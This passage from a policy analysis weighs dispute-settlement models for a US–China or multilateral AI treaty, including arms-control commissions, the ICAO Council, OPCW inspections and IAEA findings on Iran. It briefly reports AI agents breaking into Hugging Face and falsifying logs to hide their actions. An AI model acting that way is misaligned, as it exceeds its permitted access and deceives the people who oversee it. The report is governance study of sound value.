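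Scher and colleagues accept this because they think that no AI agreement is viable without the United States and China, and that other strong states will join only if membership suits their interests. They also argue that a small council can revise the rules quickly, and that because the two governments distrust each other, each would want to verify compliance for itself and give up as little autonomy as possible. They concede that "no agreement can prevent a party from taking protective actions" that it thinks are necessary for its security.

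A ruling could not physically stop a great power, but that is a weak argument against having an outside judge. A ruling could still affect whether other governments joined the power's sanctions or condemned its attack. It could also persuade a government that had misread the evidence to back down. The proposed Council has only two members, so in a dispute between them it could do neither unless one gave way.

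### The Cold War commissions

The United States and the Soviet Union also had no judge to settle disputes over their nuclear treaties. They relied on commissions of their own officials, who met in private and could decide only when both sides agreed.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, which limited defences against nuclear missiles, provided for a Standing Consultative Commission. Delegations met in Geneva at least twice a year to discuss ambiguous activities and exchange information. The commission worked fairly well in the 1970s. The Soviet Union complained that American shelters over missile silos blocked the view of its satellites, and the United States eventually changed the shelters. When the Soviet Union fell behind in dismantling several dozen old launchers, it admitted the delay and finished the job within months. American officials also asked about a Soviet air-defence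 radar that seemed to be tracking missiles in tests. The activity stopped, and in 1978 the commission agreed on a more precise definition of a forbidden test.

The Krasnoyarsk radar was a harder case. In 1983 American satellites photographed a large radar under construction in central Siberia. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory and facing outward, because one in the interior could help direct a missile defence. This radar was more than 700 km from the nearest border and faced north-east across Siberia. American officials raised the matter in the commission that year. Soviet officials replied that the radar would track objects in space, which the treaty permitted.

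The two sides disagreed about the radar's purpose, not its location or the direction it faced, and the Soviet government could keep repeating its explanation. It let a group of American congressmen visit the unfinished site in 1987 and then halted construction. In September 1989 the foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, agreed to dismantle the radar without conditions. A month later he told the Soviet legislature that the radar had violated the treaty.

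The commission deserves little credit for this. The Soviet leadership wanted a new treaty on strategic weapons, and the American government would not conclude one while the radar stood. According to later accounts by Soviet officials, their government knew that the site broke the treaty and chose it because building further north would have cost much more. Exchanging information could not settle the dispute, since the Soviet government already knew it was in violation. The two governments also never resolved Soviet complaints about American radars in Greenland and Britain.

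The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. Its Special Verification Commission worked out detailed inspection procedures in the treaty's early years. The United States accused Russia, privately in 2013 and publicly in 2014, of developing a banned cruise missile. The commission met in 2016 and 2017 without settling the dispute.

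Russia eventually put the missile's maximum range at 480 km, 4% under the treaty's 500 km limit. American intelligence officials said that Russia had tested it well beyond 500 km from a fixed launcher and over shorter distances from a mobile one. Russia displayed the missile in January 2019, but American officials stayed away because looking at a missile does not reveal how far it can fly. The United States left the treaty that August.

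This is probably the closest parallel to a dispute over an AI capability threshold. One government claimed to be just under a limit, and whether that was true depended on which tests counted. A neutral expert with the design data and flight records might have worked out the range, but the commission had no power to appoint one.

New START, a 2010 treaty between the United States and Russia on long-range nuclear weapons, set up a Bilateral Consultative Commission. The commission handled routine matters, such as which data from missile tests the two sides would exchange. It did not resolve Russia's complaint about how the United States had converted some submarine launchers and bombers so that they no longer counted under the treaty. The commission stopped functioning after Russia invaded Ukraine. Russia called off a session planned for Cairo in November 2022 and suspended its participation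 in the treaty the following February. The treaty expired in February 2026.

The commissions did best when the breach was accidental or the rule was unclear, and when complying required little sacrifice. An AI commission could probably settle how many 16-bit operations equal one 32-bit operation, or whether post-training counts towards the main limit. It would be much less likely to expose a secret training run. Time would also be a bigger problem than it was at Krasnoyarsk, where the radar remained unfinished and visible from space for six years. A laboratory could train a model in a few months and copy it to another building before the commission's next meeting.

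### Whether great powers accept outside judges

The strongest reason to let the two powers judge each other is that they may not accept any other judge. Nicaragua's case against the United States supports this. In April 1984, three days before Nicaragua sued over American support for rebels and the mining of its harbours, the United States tried to exclude Central American disputes from the jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. It had promised six months' notice before withdrawing its consent, and the court held it to that promise. The United States then left the proceedings, lost the case in 1986 and vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

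China's conduct in the South China Sea arbitration was similar. The Philippines began the case in 2013 under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, whose members accept compulsory dispute settlement. China had excluded certain disputes, as the convention allows, including those over maritime boundaries and military activities, and it refused to take part. The tribunal decided it could still hear most of the claims. In 2016 it ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to resources within the "nine-dash line", which encloses most of that sea. China called the award null and void.

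In both cases the great power had consented to jurisdiction in advance and could not prevent a ruling. Compulsory jurisdiction worked as intended, but the great power did not comply. Either leading power might also fail to comply with a ruling on frontier AI, since both governments regard the technology as a matter of national security.

Other cases make the claim look too broad. Britain was the world's leading naval power when it agreed to arbitrate American claims over the *Alabama* and other warships, which British yards had built for the Confederacy. The tribunal awarded the United States $15.5 million in 1872, and Britain paid. The United States sued Iran at the International Court of Justice over the seizure of its embassy in 1979, and has since defended itself there in cases brought under particular treaties. Both the United States and China have taken part in many trade cases at the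 World Trade Organization.

The American record also shows that a government can take part in a case in good faith and then prevent similar cases by leaving the treaty that gave the court jurisdiction. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had denied Mexican prisoners on death row their right to consular help. The next year, the United States withdrew from the protocol that had given the court jurisdiction. In 2018 the court ordered the United States to lift some sanctions on Iran for humanitarian reasons, and the American government announced that it was ending the 1955 treaty on which Iran had based its case.

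China prefers procedures that leave the final decision to the parties. In 2025 it led the creation of the International Organization for Mediation in Hong Kong, which mediates disputes when the parties consent. China might therefore accept a mediator or a conciliation commission in an AI agreement, even if it would not accept a court.

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos examined a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security in *If Only Half of International Agreements Have Dispute Resolution Provisions, Which Half Needs Explaining?* (2007). About half of them had a clause on resolving disputes. Such clauses were more common where governments had strong incentives to cheat, were uncertain about the future or might later be tempted to break their promises.

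An AI agreement would have all of those problems, so this evidence suggests it would include a dispute clause. But such a clause may provide only for talks, and most treaties are not between two rival nuclear powers. The Cold War treaties also involved strong incentives to cheat, and their drafters chose commissions. Koremenos's findings are stronger evidence that states see a need for dispute settlement than that the United States and China would accept binding settlement.

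Historically, great powers have sometimes accepted an outside judge when the stakes were limited, but they have tended to resist or withdraw when a ruling affected their security. An AI agreement could therefore send narrow questions, such as how to count 8-bit operations, to a neutral body and leave accusations of deliberate cheating to the two governments. The MIRI draft provides less than this, because it lets either power veto the technical body's answers.

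### The US–China dialogue since September 2026

The United States and China have not yet set up even a consultative commission. At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for communicating about incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes both governments' announcements. The American text calls the talks a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while the English version of the Chinese text calls them the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

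The difference in names is harmless while the governments are only talking, but it could cause trouble in a binding agreement. Scher and colleagues use "superintelligence" for an AI able to destroy humanity, while the White House uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. A rule about superintelligence incidents might therefore cover almost no incidents under the first meaning and almost any AI incident under the second.

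The announcements left unclear most of how the channel would work. The American one gave no starting date and did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to disclose, according to *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) in the Greek technology publication InfoCom. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo says each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two governments would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He thinks one likely trigger would be an AI agent, a system that acts on its own, gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country.

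Even with a clear threshold, the two governments could still disagree about an incident. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, quoted in the same article, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. If an American laboratory's agent broke into a Chinese hospital's network, the American government would report an accident, but the Chinese government might suspect an attack. They could exchange these accounts through the channel, but nobody would be responsible for deciding which was right.

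The evidence might also be unreliable. In 2026, agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. VOA cites a report that the agents falsified logs to hide what they had done. A government could therefore pass on false information in good faith. The other side would have trouble telling this from a lie, so a joint technical team would be more useful than a telephone line.

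On 11 November, *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, quoted the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the two countries had established the dialogue. He also expected them to exchange good practice for testing advanced models before release. This could eventually reduce disputes about evaluations, since each government would be less likely to be surprised by the other's results. The article reported that the incident channel was still being set up.

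Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen later that month. Bessent then told CNBC that they had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. The commitment did not appear in any written statement from the meeting, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. If one government later accused the other of breaking it, they would first have to agree on what their leaders had promised. It is unclear, for example, whether a human who approves a hundred targets a minute counts as involved.

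As of early December 2026, neither government appears to have announced that the incident channel is working or proposed a way to settle disagreements about AI. Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be about as much as current relations allow. The MIRI drafters also expected a slow start. Their suggested path begins with joint declarations and secure communication channels, and the Council comes only at the fourth of six stages.

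## Decision by a council of states: the ICAO record

A council of two can't decide anything when its members disagree, but the fifteen-member council in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* could outvote an accused government. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) already has a council of this kind. The Convention on International Civil Aviation, signed in Chicago in 1944, created ICAO, which is now a UN agency in Montreal with 193 member states. Every three years the members elect the Council, which had 36 seats in 2025 and is due to grow. The Council mainly does technical work, such as adopting standards for aircraft, pilots and airports, but it also decides disputes between states about the convention.

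### The procedure

Articles 84 to 88 of the Chicago Convention set out the main steps for settling a dispute, and the Council's own rules add the details. ICAO's *Frequently Asked Questions* reproduces the articles, and ICAO's *Final Report of the Working Group* (2024) contains the rules.

1. The states try to negotiate. The ICJ requires a genuine attempt, but the complaining state can move on once talks "reach a point of futility or deadlock".
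2. Any state concerned can then apply to the Council. It sets out the facts, the law and the remedy it wants, and the accused state answers by a date that the Council fixes.
3. The Council examines the case itself or appoints a committee of five representatives from uninvolved states, which reports its findings. It can commission an inquiry or an expert opinion. At any point before the decision, it can invite the parties back to negotiations and, if they agree, appoint a conciliator.
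4. The Council votes. No member may vote on a dispute to which it is a party.
5. The losing side has 60 days to appeal to the ICJ or to an arbitral tribunal that both sides accept. The result of the appeal is final and binding.
6. If a state is in default, the Assembly of all members must suspend its voting rights. If an airline disobeys a final decision, every member must close its airspace to that airline.

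Every state accepts this procedure when it joins ICAO. If an AI agreement copied it, state B could not avoid a decision by prolonging the talks, as it could under Miotti's draft. Staying away from the hearings would not help B either, because the Council, like the ICJ, can decide in a party's absence.

The penalty for airlines looks much stronger than the penalty for states. An airline barred from other countries' airspace loses most of its international business, while a government that loses its ICAO vote can carry on as before. Members of an AI agreement could similarly promise to stop selling chips and computing services to a laboratory that defied a final ruling.

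Leloudas explains in *The ICAO Council and Settlement of Differences between States* that a Council decision on whether an international airline is obeying the convention remains in effect during an appeal, unless the Council chooses otherwise. An appeal suspends all other Council decisions. An AI agreement would do well to apply the airline rule to decisions about training runs, because a laboratory could otherwise finish a forbidden run before the appeal ended.

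### Governments as judges

Council members represent their governments and normally vote on instructions from home. That is appropriate for adopting a standard on runway lighting, but a judge is supposed to decide without instructions. The ban on voting in one's own case only partly solves this, since it covers only the parties. When Australia and the Netherlands accused Russia of shooting down an airliner, Australia had a seat but could not vote, while Britain and Germany could vote even though they had also lost citizens on the flight.

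The rules require the Council to give reasons, but ICAO's working group found that the Council generally did not, particularly after secret ballots. Without reasons, the losing government doesn't learn which of its arguments failed, and a court hearing the appeal has little to review.

The Council's voting rule can also prevent a decision. Deciding a dispute requires a majority of the whole membership, or 19 votes out of 36, even if some members cannot vote. If ten members could not vote because they were parties to the case, a complaint would need 19 of the remaining 26 votes, or 73%, and every abstention would in effect count against it. A case with that many parties is conceivable, because Russia has begun proceedings against every EU member, the United States, Britain and several other states over aviation sanctions.

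### Ten cases

States rarely use the procedure. The table lists all the cases they brought to the Council through 2025 except Russia's complaint about sanctions.

| Filed | Parties and subject | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1952 | India v. Pakistan, flights to Afghanistan | Settled |
| 1967 | United Kingdom v. Spain, airspace near Gibraltar | Shelved |
| 1971 | Pakistan v. India, a ban on overflights | Dropped by agreement after an ICJ ruling on jurisdiction |
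| 1996 | Cuba v. United States, overflights | Settled |
| 2000 | United States v. fifteen European states, aircraft noise | Settled |
| 2016 | Brazil v. United States, a mid-air collision | No ruling on the merits |
| 2017 | Qatar v. four neighbours, closed airspace (two cases) | Settled |
| 2022 | Australia and the Netherlands v. Russia, flight MH17 | Ruling against Russia, under appeal |
| 2024 | Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom v. Iran, flight PS752 | Ruling on jurisdiction, under appeal |

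Six of the ten cases ended by agreement, and only one produced a decision on the merits (whether the accused state had broken the rules). ICAO (2025) described that decision, made in May 2025, as the first in its history. The case over flight PS752, which Iranian forces shot down in 2020, has not reached the merits. Iran appealed to the ICJ against a Council decision on jurisdiction (*Application Instituting Proceedings*, 2025).

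The aircraft noise case shows how a council can help settle a dispute without ruling on it. The EU had restricted older aircraft fitted with noise-reducing devices, and the United States complained to the ICAO Council that these aircraft met ICAO's noise standard. The Council refused to dismiss the complaint. While the case was pending, ICAO's members agreed on a new approach to noise around airports. The EU then repealed its rule, and the United States dropped the case. An AI council that also wrote the rules for counting computation could end a dispute over how to count 8-bit operations in the same way, by agreeing on a conversion rate for future runs and taking no action on the disputed run.

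It is harder to say how many of the other settlements the Council brought about. A pending vote gives both sides a reason to compromise, especially if neither can predict the result. But a government that expected no vote would have felt little pressure to compromise, and for most of ICAO's history that expectation was reasonable.

### Qatar's closed airspace

On 5 June 2017 Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates broke off relations with Qatar, which they accused of supporting terrorism, and closed their airspace to Qatari aircraft. Qatar first asked the Council for urgent practical help. The Council held a special session in July, and ICAO's staff worked with the governments on emergency routes over the Gulf. Qatar then filed two cases, one under the Chicago Convention and one under a related treaty on overflight.

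The four governments argued that closing their airspace was a lawful response to Qatar's breaches of other agreements. To judge that defence, the Council would have to decide whether Qatar had supported terrorism. The governments said this was the real dispute and that an aviation body could not properly decide it. The Council rejected the objection in 2018 without giving reasons, and the four governments appealed to the ICJ.

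The court ruled for Qatar on 14 July 2020. It held that the Council has jurisdiction over a disagreement about the convention even when the disagreement is part of a wider dispute. It accepted that the Council consists of state representatives and is not a judicial institution in the proper sense, but held that the Council could consider matters outside aviation if it did so only to decide an aviation dispute. According to *Appeal Relating to the Jurisdiction of the ICAO Council* (2021) in the *American Journal of International Law*, the judgment confirmed the approach the court took in 1972, when India appealed against the Council's decision to hear Pakistan's complaint.

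This part of the ruling would matter a great deal for AI, because a government accused of exceeding a compute threshold would very likely plead national security or say that it was responding to a rival's secret programme. If such a plea were enough to end the case, every accused government would make it.

The four governments also complained that the Council had voted without deliberating or giving reasons. *The Flight MH17 Case and the Scope of the Appellate Jurisdiction* (Foysal, 2025) notes that the court saw no need to decide whether such faults could undo a legally correct decision. That is reasonable for a question of law, which judges can answer for themselves. It would be less reassuring in a dispute about utilisation, where a careless first hearing might fail to secure logs that an appeal court could not recover.

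The Council never ruled on whether the closures were legal. In January 2021 the governments settled the dispute politically, and Qatar ended its cases. The Council had let Qatar's complaint go ahead even though Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had Council seats when the dispute began and Qatar had none. This is some evidence that Council members do not simply protect one another.

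### Flight MH17

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine, where Russian-backed separatists were fighting Ukrainian forces. All 298 people on board died. A Dutch-led criminal investigation concluded that the missile system came from a Russian military unit. Russia denies responsibility.

Australia and the Netherlands brought a case against Russia before the Council in March 2022, after talks with Russia had broken down. They relied on Article 3 *bis* of the Chicago Convention, under which states must not use weapons against civil aircraft in flight. Russia objected to the Council's jurisdiction and lost, then withdrew in 2024, complaining of bias. On 12 May 2025, the Council voted that Russia had broken its obligations. Government of the Netherlands' *ICAO Council* (2025) reports that a large majority supported the finding.

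The Council issued its written decision on 30 June 2025, this time with reasons. It also told Russia to negotiate with the two governments over reparations. Russia appealed to the ICJ that September and filed its full written case on 29 June 2026. According to *Россия в суде ООН намерена вскрыть предвзятость расследователей по MH17* (2026), by the Russian state news agency Prime, the appeal has nine grounds, and the Council's decision is suspended while the court considers the appeal. The court does not appear to have ruled as of early December 2026.

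One ground of appeal concerns Article 89, which preserves the "freedom of action" of states in case of war. Russia argues that the convention therefore does not cover an attack during an armed conflict. The Council read the article more narrowly, saying that military operations do not violate Article 3 *bis* if they comply with international humanitarian law, which governs how wars are fought. Pezzano (2026), in *Can an Aggressor Invoke Article 89 of the Chicago Convention*, argues that a state which starts a war illegally cannot use the exception at all, but concedes that this rule would be difficult to apply here, because no authoritative body has determined that Russia was the aggressor in eastern Ukraine in 2014. A broad exception for war or national security in an AI agreement would give an accused government a similar argument that the body hearing the dispute lacks jurisdiction.

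Russia also objects to the evidence. The Council relied on reports by the Dutch Safety Board and a joint investigation team, and one of the complainants, the Netherlands, had helped produce both. In TASS's *ICAO chooses to simply rubber-stamp MH17 crash investigation*, a Russian foreign ministry spokeswoman complains that the Council did not conduct its own investigation and that its members are not "independent justices or arbitrators".

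The description of the members is accurate, and the complaint about the evidence would be fair in many cases. The equivalent in an AI dispute would be ruling against B based on tests by A's own institute. But the Council had few alternatives to this evidence eight years after a crash in a war zone, and Russia gave up its chance to contest the reports in the final phase. In July 2025 the European Court of Human Rights, whose judges do not represent governments, also held Russia responsible. The Council may well have reached the right answer despite its composition.

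The ICJ must now decide how closely to review the Council's decision. Foysal expects it to re-examine both the facts and the law, which it has never done in an appeal from the Council, but thinks it should show some deference to the Council's assessment of the evidence. Otherwise the Council's hearing would do little more than prepare the parties for the appeal. Deference is easier to justify when the first body investigated independently, so the court has good reason to examine the Dutch reports closely.

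### Reforming the rules

Between 2019 and 2023, ICAO had experts from 23 countries review the Council's rules. Some came from Russia and both its accusers, and others from Qatar and two of the states it had sued. The group proposed letting the Council order interim measures, which preserve the situation until a case is decided. The Council could do this to protect a party's rights or the safety of aviation, even if no party asked. Some delegations thought this power was inappropriate for a body of governments. For AI, it would be the most useful of the proposed changes, because a council could pause a suspicious training run within days.

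The group also proposed practical guidance for the parties, a limit on the exchange of written arguments about jurisdiction, and publication of the case record after a decision on the merits. It could not agree on how to make the Council explain its decisions. A proposal for a standing list of experts won little support. The group left ICAO's Legal Committee to consider whether members who cannot vote should still count towards the majority.

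There are reasonable arguments for the present system. Government representatives can negotiate, and the rules let them return a dispute to the parties at almost any stage. Flexible deadlines and closed meetings make negotiation easier, which is partly why the group rejected fixed time limits and wanted most records kept private while a case is pending. With ten cases in eighty years, a permanent court for aviation would have had little to do. Parties can also appeal to the ICJ, where independent judges can correct the Council's mistakes.

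An AI agreement could keep these advantages and improve on the Council by replacing the committee of five government representatives with engineers and lawyers who belong to no delegation. They would publish findings of fact and a recommendation, and the agreement's council would have to explain any departure from either before it voted.

### Audits without a ruling

ICAO also has a safety audit programme, separate from its dispute procedure. Auditors check whether a government has adequate aviation laws, enough qualified inspectors and a working system for licensing airlines. ICAO publishes the results and warns other members if the government fails to fix a "significant safety concern". An audit does not require a complaint, and the auditors do not decide whether one state has wronged another.

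Such a finding can still lead other states to restrict a country's airlines. After auditors reported serious failings in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights. Governments also contest the findings. In a 2025 paper on ICAO's website, Russia called the safety warning against it political and asked for decisions based solely on technical considerations.

Auditors under an AI agreement could examine B's testing institute in the same way, checking its staff, its access to models and its independence from the laboratories. They might discover, years before A had reason to complain, that the institute routinely tested models without tools. The audit would not establish whether a particular model had crossed a threshold.

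### A council for AI

A decision by a council that all members elect carries the authority of the whole membership, which a ruling by two great powers lacks. Elections can also remove an unpopular government from the council. Russia failed to win a seat on the ICAO Council in 2022 and again in September 2025. Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia loses bid to secure seat on UN aviation authority council* (2025) reports that, before the later vote, a European Commission spokesperson called it "unacceptable" for a state that endangered air passengers to sit on the Council. The United States or China would probably not stay in an AI agreement whose members had voted it off the council, so the permanent seats in *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* make sense. The draft also does not stop an accused member from voting on its own case, which is harder to defend.

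Bloc voting would probably be a worse problem in an AI council than it is in aviation. Secret ballots make it difficult to know how common it is at ICAO, but most members have a common interest in keeping the rules predictable. Their airlines fly over other countries, and foreign airlines fly over theirs, so a government that excuses an illegal airspace closure may later suffer from one itself. Few countries have laboratories that could break a limit on frontier AI, while many more depend on the United States or China for chips, models or military protection and would have that in mind when they voted.

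Technical staff can reduce this problem by giving members a common set of facts. In 2021 Belarus used a false bomb threat to divert a Ryanair flight and arrested a journalist on board. The Council asked ICAO's staff to investigate, and they obtained evidence from an air traffic controller who had been on duty in Minsk. The Council condemned Belarus in 2022, though no state had filed a case under Article 84. An AI council would need its own engineers for such work, much as arms control boards rely on weapons inspectors' reports when they vote.

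## Findings by weapons inspectorates and their governing boards

Arms control treaties often leave inspectors to establish the facts and a board of governments to decide whether those facts amount to a breach, after which the UN Security Council may act against the offender. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) works this way, as does the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that governments are not diverting nuclear material to weapons.

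A weapons inspectorate's governing board can act on the inspectors' report even if no government has complained, unlike the councils that hear cases between states. Inspectors who only report facts are less exposed to political pressure, but the governments on the board can still ignore a sound report or read too much into a weak one.

### Clarification and challenge inspections

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Article IX*, a government that suspects another can ask it for an explanation, and the other must answer within 10 days. The suspicious government can also go through the OPCW's Executive Council, which has 41 member states:

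1. The Council passes the question on within 24 hours.
2. The accused state answers within 10 days, and the Council forwards the answer within another 24 hours.
3. If the answer is inadequate, the complaining government can have the Council ask again. The Council may also have a group of experts examine the available information and report on the facts.
4. If the government is still dissatisfied, it can request a special session of the Council, which can recommend a solution.
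5. If the doubts remain 60 days after the original request, or are urgent, the government can ask for a special session of the Conference, in which every member state has a seat.

The 10-day limit guarantees a reply, but the reply may not be useful. In 2021 dozens of governments used the procedure to question Russia about the poisoning of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny with a nerve agent, and Russia responded with questions of its own. Russia had also invited OPCW inspectors, but the organisation's director-general, Fernando Arias, said Russia's conditions had prevented the visit, according to the Daily Times. B could likewise meet the deadline by simply stating that its laboratory had obeyed the law.

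A government can skip these steps and request a challenge inspection of any site in another member state, which has no right to refuse. The inspectors can arrive in the country 12 hours after the state learns of the request. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention, and it must decide within 12 hours by a three-quarters majority of all its members, or 31 of 41. Neither the accuser nor the accused may take part in the decision, so when both have seats, the inspection goes ahead if at least nine of the other 39 members vote for it, abstain or stay away.

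Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state may protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. It can also refuse an observer from the accusing state, although the inspectors will record the refusal. It has up to 108 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to let them into the site. That delay is tolerable for nerve agents, which leave residues, but too long for training logs, which could be deleted in that time.

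After an inspection, the inspectors report what they found and how well the inspected state cooperated. The Executive Council then considers whether there was a breach and whether the accuser abused its right to an inspection. If the accuser did abuse that right, it may have to pay some of the cost. An AI agreement could use a rule like this, because a government might request an inspection mainly to see a rival's model.

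A finding against a state is harder to obtain than an inspection. The Executive Council of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) decides matters of substance by a two-thirds majority, or 28 votes, according to NTI. It can ask the state to correct the situation, make recommendations to the Conference of the States Parties if the state does not, and take grave and urgent cases directly to the UN. Under Article XII of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Conference can suspend a state's rights in the organisation and recommend collective measures to the other members, but it cannot impose UN sanctions.

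Article XIV lets parties refer a dispute to the ICJ by mutual consent. It also lets the Council or the Conference ask the court for an advisory opinion on a legal question, with the UN General Assembly's permission. A similar provision would be useful in an AI agreement because a council could ask whether post-training counts towards the main limit before any government had accused another of exceeding it.

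### A right that nobody uses

No government appears to have requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. In the convention's first five years, the United States repeatedly accused Iran of breaking it but did not request an inspection, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies.

Governments probably hold back from requesting inspections because a request is risky for the accuser. If the inspectors find nothing, they will seem to have cleared the accused state. The request must include the information behind the suspicion, which may expose a spy or a method of surveillance. The accused state could retaliate by requesting an inspection of the accuser. The longer the procedure goes unused, the more hostile the first request will look.

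On 7 April 2018 a chemical attack killed dozens of people in Douma, Syria. A week later the United States, Britain and France bombed three Syrian sites that they linked to chemical weapons. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead. It also questions the choice of one target, a research centre at Barzah, where OPCW inspectors had seen no sign of banned activity in November 2017. Inspecting the three sites would have tested the claim that they were part of a weapons programme, though it might not have established who attacked Douma. An AI agreement that permits attacks on data centres could at least require the attacker to request an inspection first.

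Another solution is to let the inspectorate itself demand access. The IAEA's director-general can call for a "special inspection", and in February 1993 he asked North Korea to open two suspicious sites. North Korea refused, and within two months the agency's board found it in non-compliance. No government had to make the accusation, and the refusal gave the board a specific act to judge.

### Naming the attacker in Syria

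Inspectors can often establish that someone broke a rule without establishing who. The OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission in Syria could determine whether an attack had involved chemical weapons, but it had no mandate to say who was responsible, according to the International Peace Institute (2017). A joint UN-OPCW body had the job of identifying those responsible until late 2017, when Russia, Syria's ally, vetoed its renewal in the Security Council.

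Britain then called a special session of the OPCW Conference. In June 2018 the members voted by 82 to 24 to have the organisation's own staff identify those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The proposal needed two-thirds of the votes cast, not counting abstentions, and received 77%.

Russia objected that only the Security Council could assign blame and that the members had given the organisation a power not found in the convention. The members did avoid a formal amendment, which Russia could have blocked by voting against it. But the power was less new than Russia claimed. The International Peace Institute explains that inspectors conducting an investigation under Article IX already look into whether a member state has used a chemical weapon. Russia's reading would also have left the question to the Security Council, where Russia has a veto.

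The new investigators reported in 2020 that there were "reasonable grounds to believe" that Syrian government forces had carried out several attacks in March 2017. This was the first time the OPCW's staff had formally accused a member state of using chemical weapons, according to Arms Control Law's *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The Executive Council responded that July by giving Syria 90 days to declare its remaining weapons and facilities. Arias later told the members that Syria had completed none of the required measures. The Conference suspended Syria's right to vote in April 2021, but this does not seem to have changed Syria's behaviour. Inspectors gained wide access only after rebels overthrew the government in December 2024.

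Attribution would be a problem for AI too. Inspectors might prove that someone in a country had carried out a forbidden training run but be unable to establish whether the government had ordered it or known about it. If the agreement gave inspectors the power to investigate government involvement from the start, an accused government could not object later that they had exceeded their mandate.

### The IAEA Board and Iran

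The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members. The outgoing Board chooses 13 of them, mainly countries with advanced nuclear technology, and the agency's full membership elects the other 22. In practice the United States, Russia and China always have seats, but none has a veto. The Board finds a state in non-compliance by a simple majority, not counting abstentions.

The statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does not specify how serious a breach must be for the Board of Governors to find a state in non-compliance. In 2004 inspectors reported that South Korean scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium. The Board expressed concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance, as it did Iran a year later. The difference is defensible, since Iran had concealed a much larger programme and South Korea had cooperated, but the Board did not set a rule for deciding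 later cases. The board of an AI agreement would have similar discretion over a training run 2% above the compute limit unless the agreement specified how to treat it.

The Board again found Iran in non-compliance on 12 June 2025, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions, according to UN Geneva (2025). AFP's *UN nuclear watchdog slams Iran's 'non-compliance'* (2025) reports that Russia, China and Burkina Faso voted against. Two members did not vote. The 19 governments in favour made up just over half of the Board.

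Inspectors had found traces of uranium at places where Iran had never declared any nuclear material, and Iran had not explained them credibly. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) records three findings by the agency's Board of Governors. The Board found that Iran's failure to cooperate was itself non-compliance. It also found that the agency could not verify that Iran had diverted no nuclear material to weapons, though it did not find that Iran was building a bomb. Finally, it found that the case raised questions within the Security Council's competence, because the director-general could give no assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful.

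An AI board could also treat a failure to cooperate as a breach in its own right. If a government deleted its training logs, the board could find that it had broken its duty to keep them, without deciding how large the training run was. But other governments may treat such a finding as proof of something worse. In June 2025, the International Atomic Energy Agency's board found that Iran had breached its safeguards obligations, partly by failing to cooperate with inspectors. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, and the United States soon joined in. Israel must have planned the attack well before the vote, so the finding is unlikely to have caused it, but the finding did give the attackers an argument for it.

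The IAEA Board put off reporting Iran to the Security Council. Doing so took a second resolution and another fifteen months. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran* and Dawn's *IAEA board passes resolution demanding Iran report uranium stocks* (2026) report the votes held in between.

| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
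| 20 November 2025 | Told Iran to comply fully | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| 10 June 2026 | Told Iran to declare its enriched uranium and admit inspectors | 21 | 3 | 10 |
| 9 September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

If the Board had needed two-thirds of its whole membership, or 24 votes, all four resolutions would have failed.

Iran's ambassador said that the attacks had made inspections of the bombed sites "materially impossible". A deputy foreign minister, quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026), accused Iran's opponents of disrupting inspections and then using the disruption as a pretext. The complaint is reasonable for the bombed sites, but the original finding concerned traces that inspectors had been investigating for years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting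 Iran to UN Security Council*. An attack on a data centre could likewise destroy the records needed to judge whether the attack was justified.

Russia and China joined Iran in a statement that the IAEA Board's referral to the UN Security Council "lacks a legal basis", according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026). This objection is weak, since the agency's statute requires the Board to report non-compliance. Russia's and China's vetoes matter more, because they make action by the Security Council unlikely. After the Board's previous referral, in 2006, both countries let the Council impose sanctions.

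### The Iran deal's reversed vote

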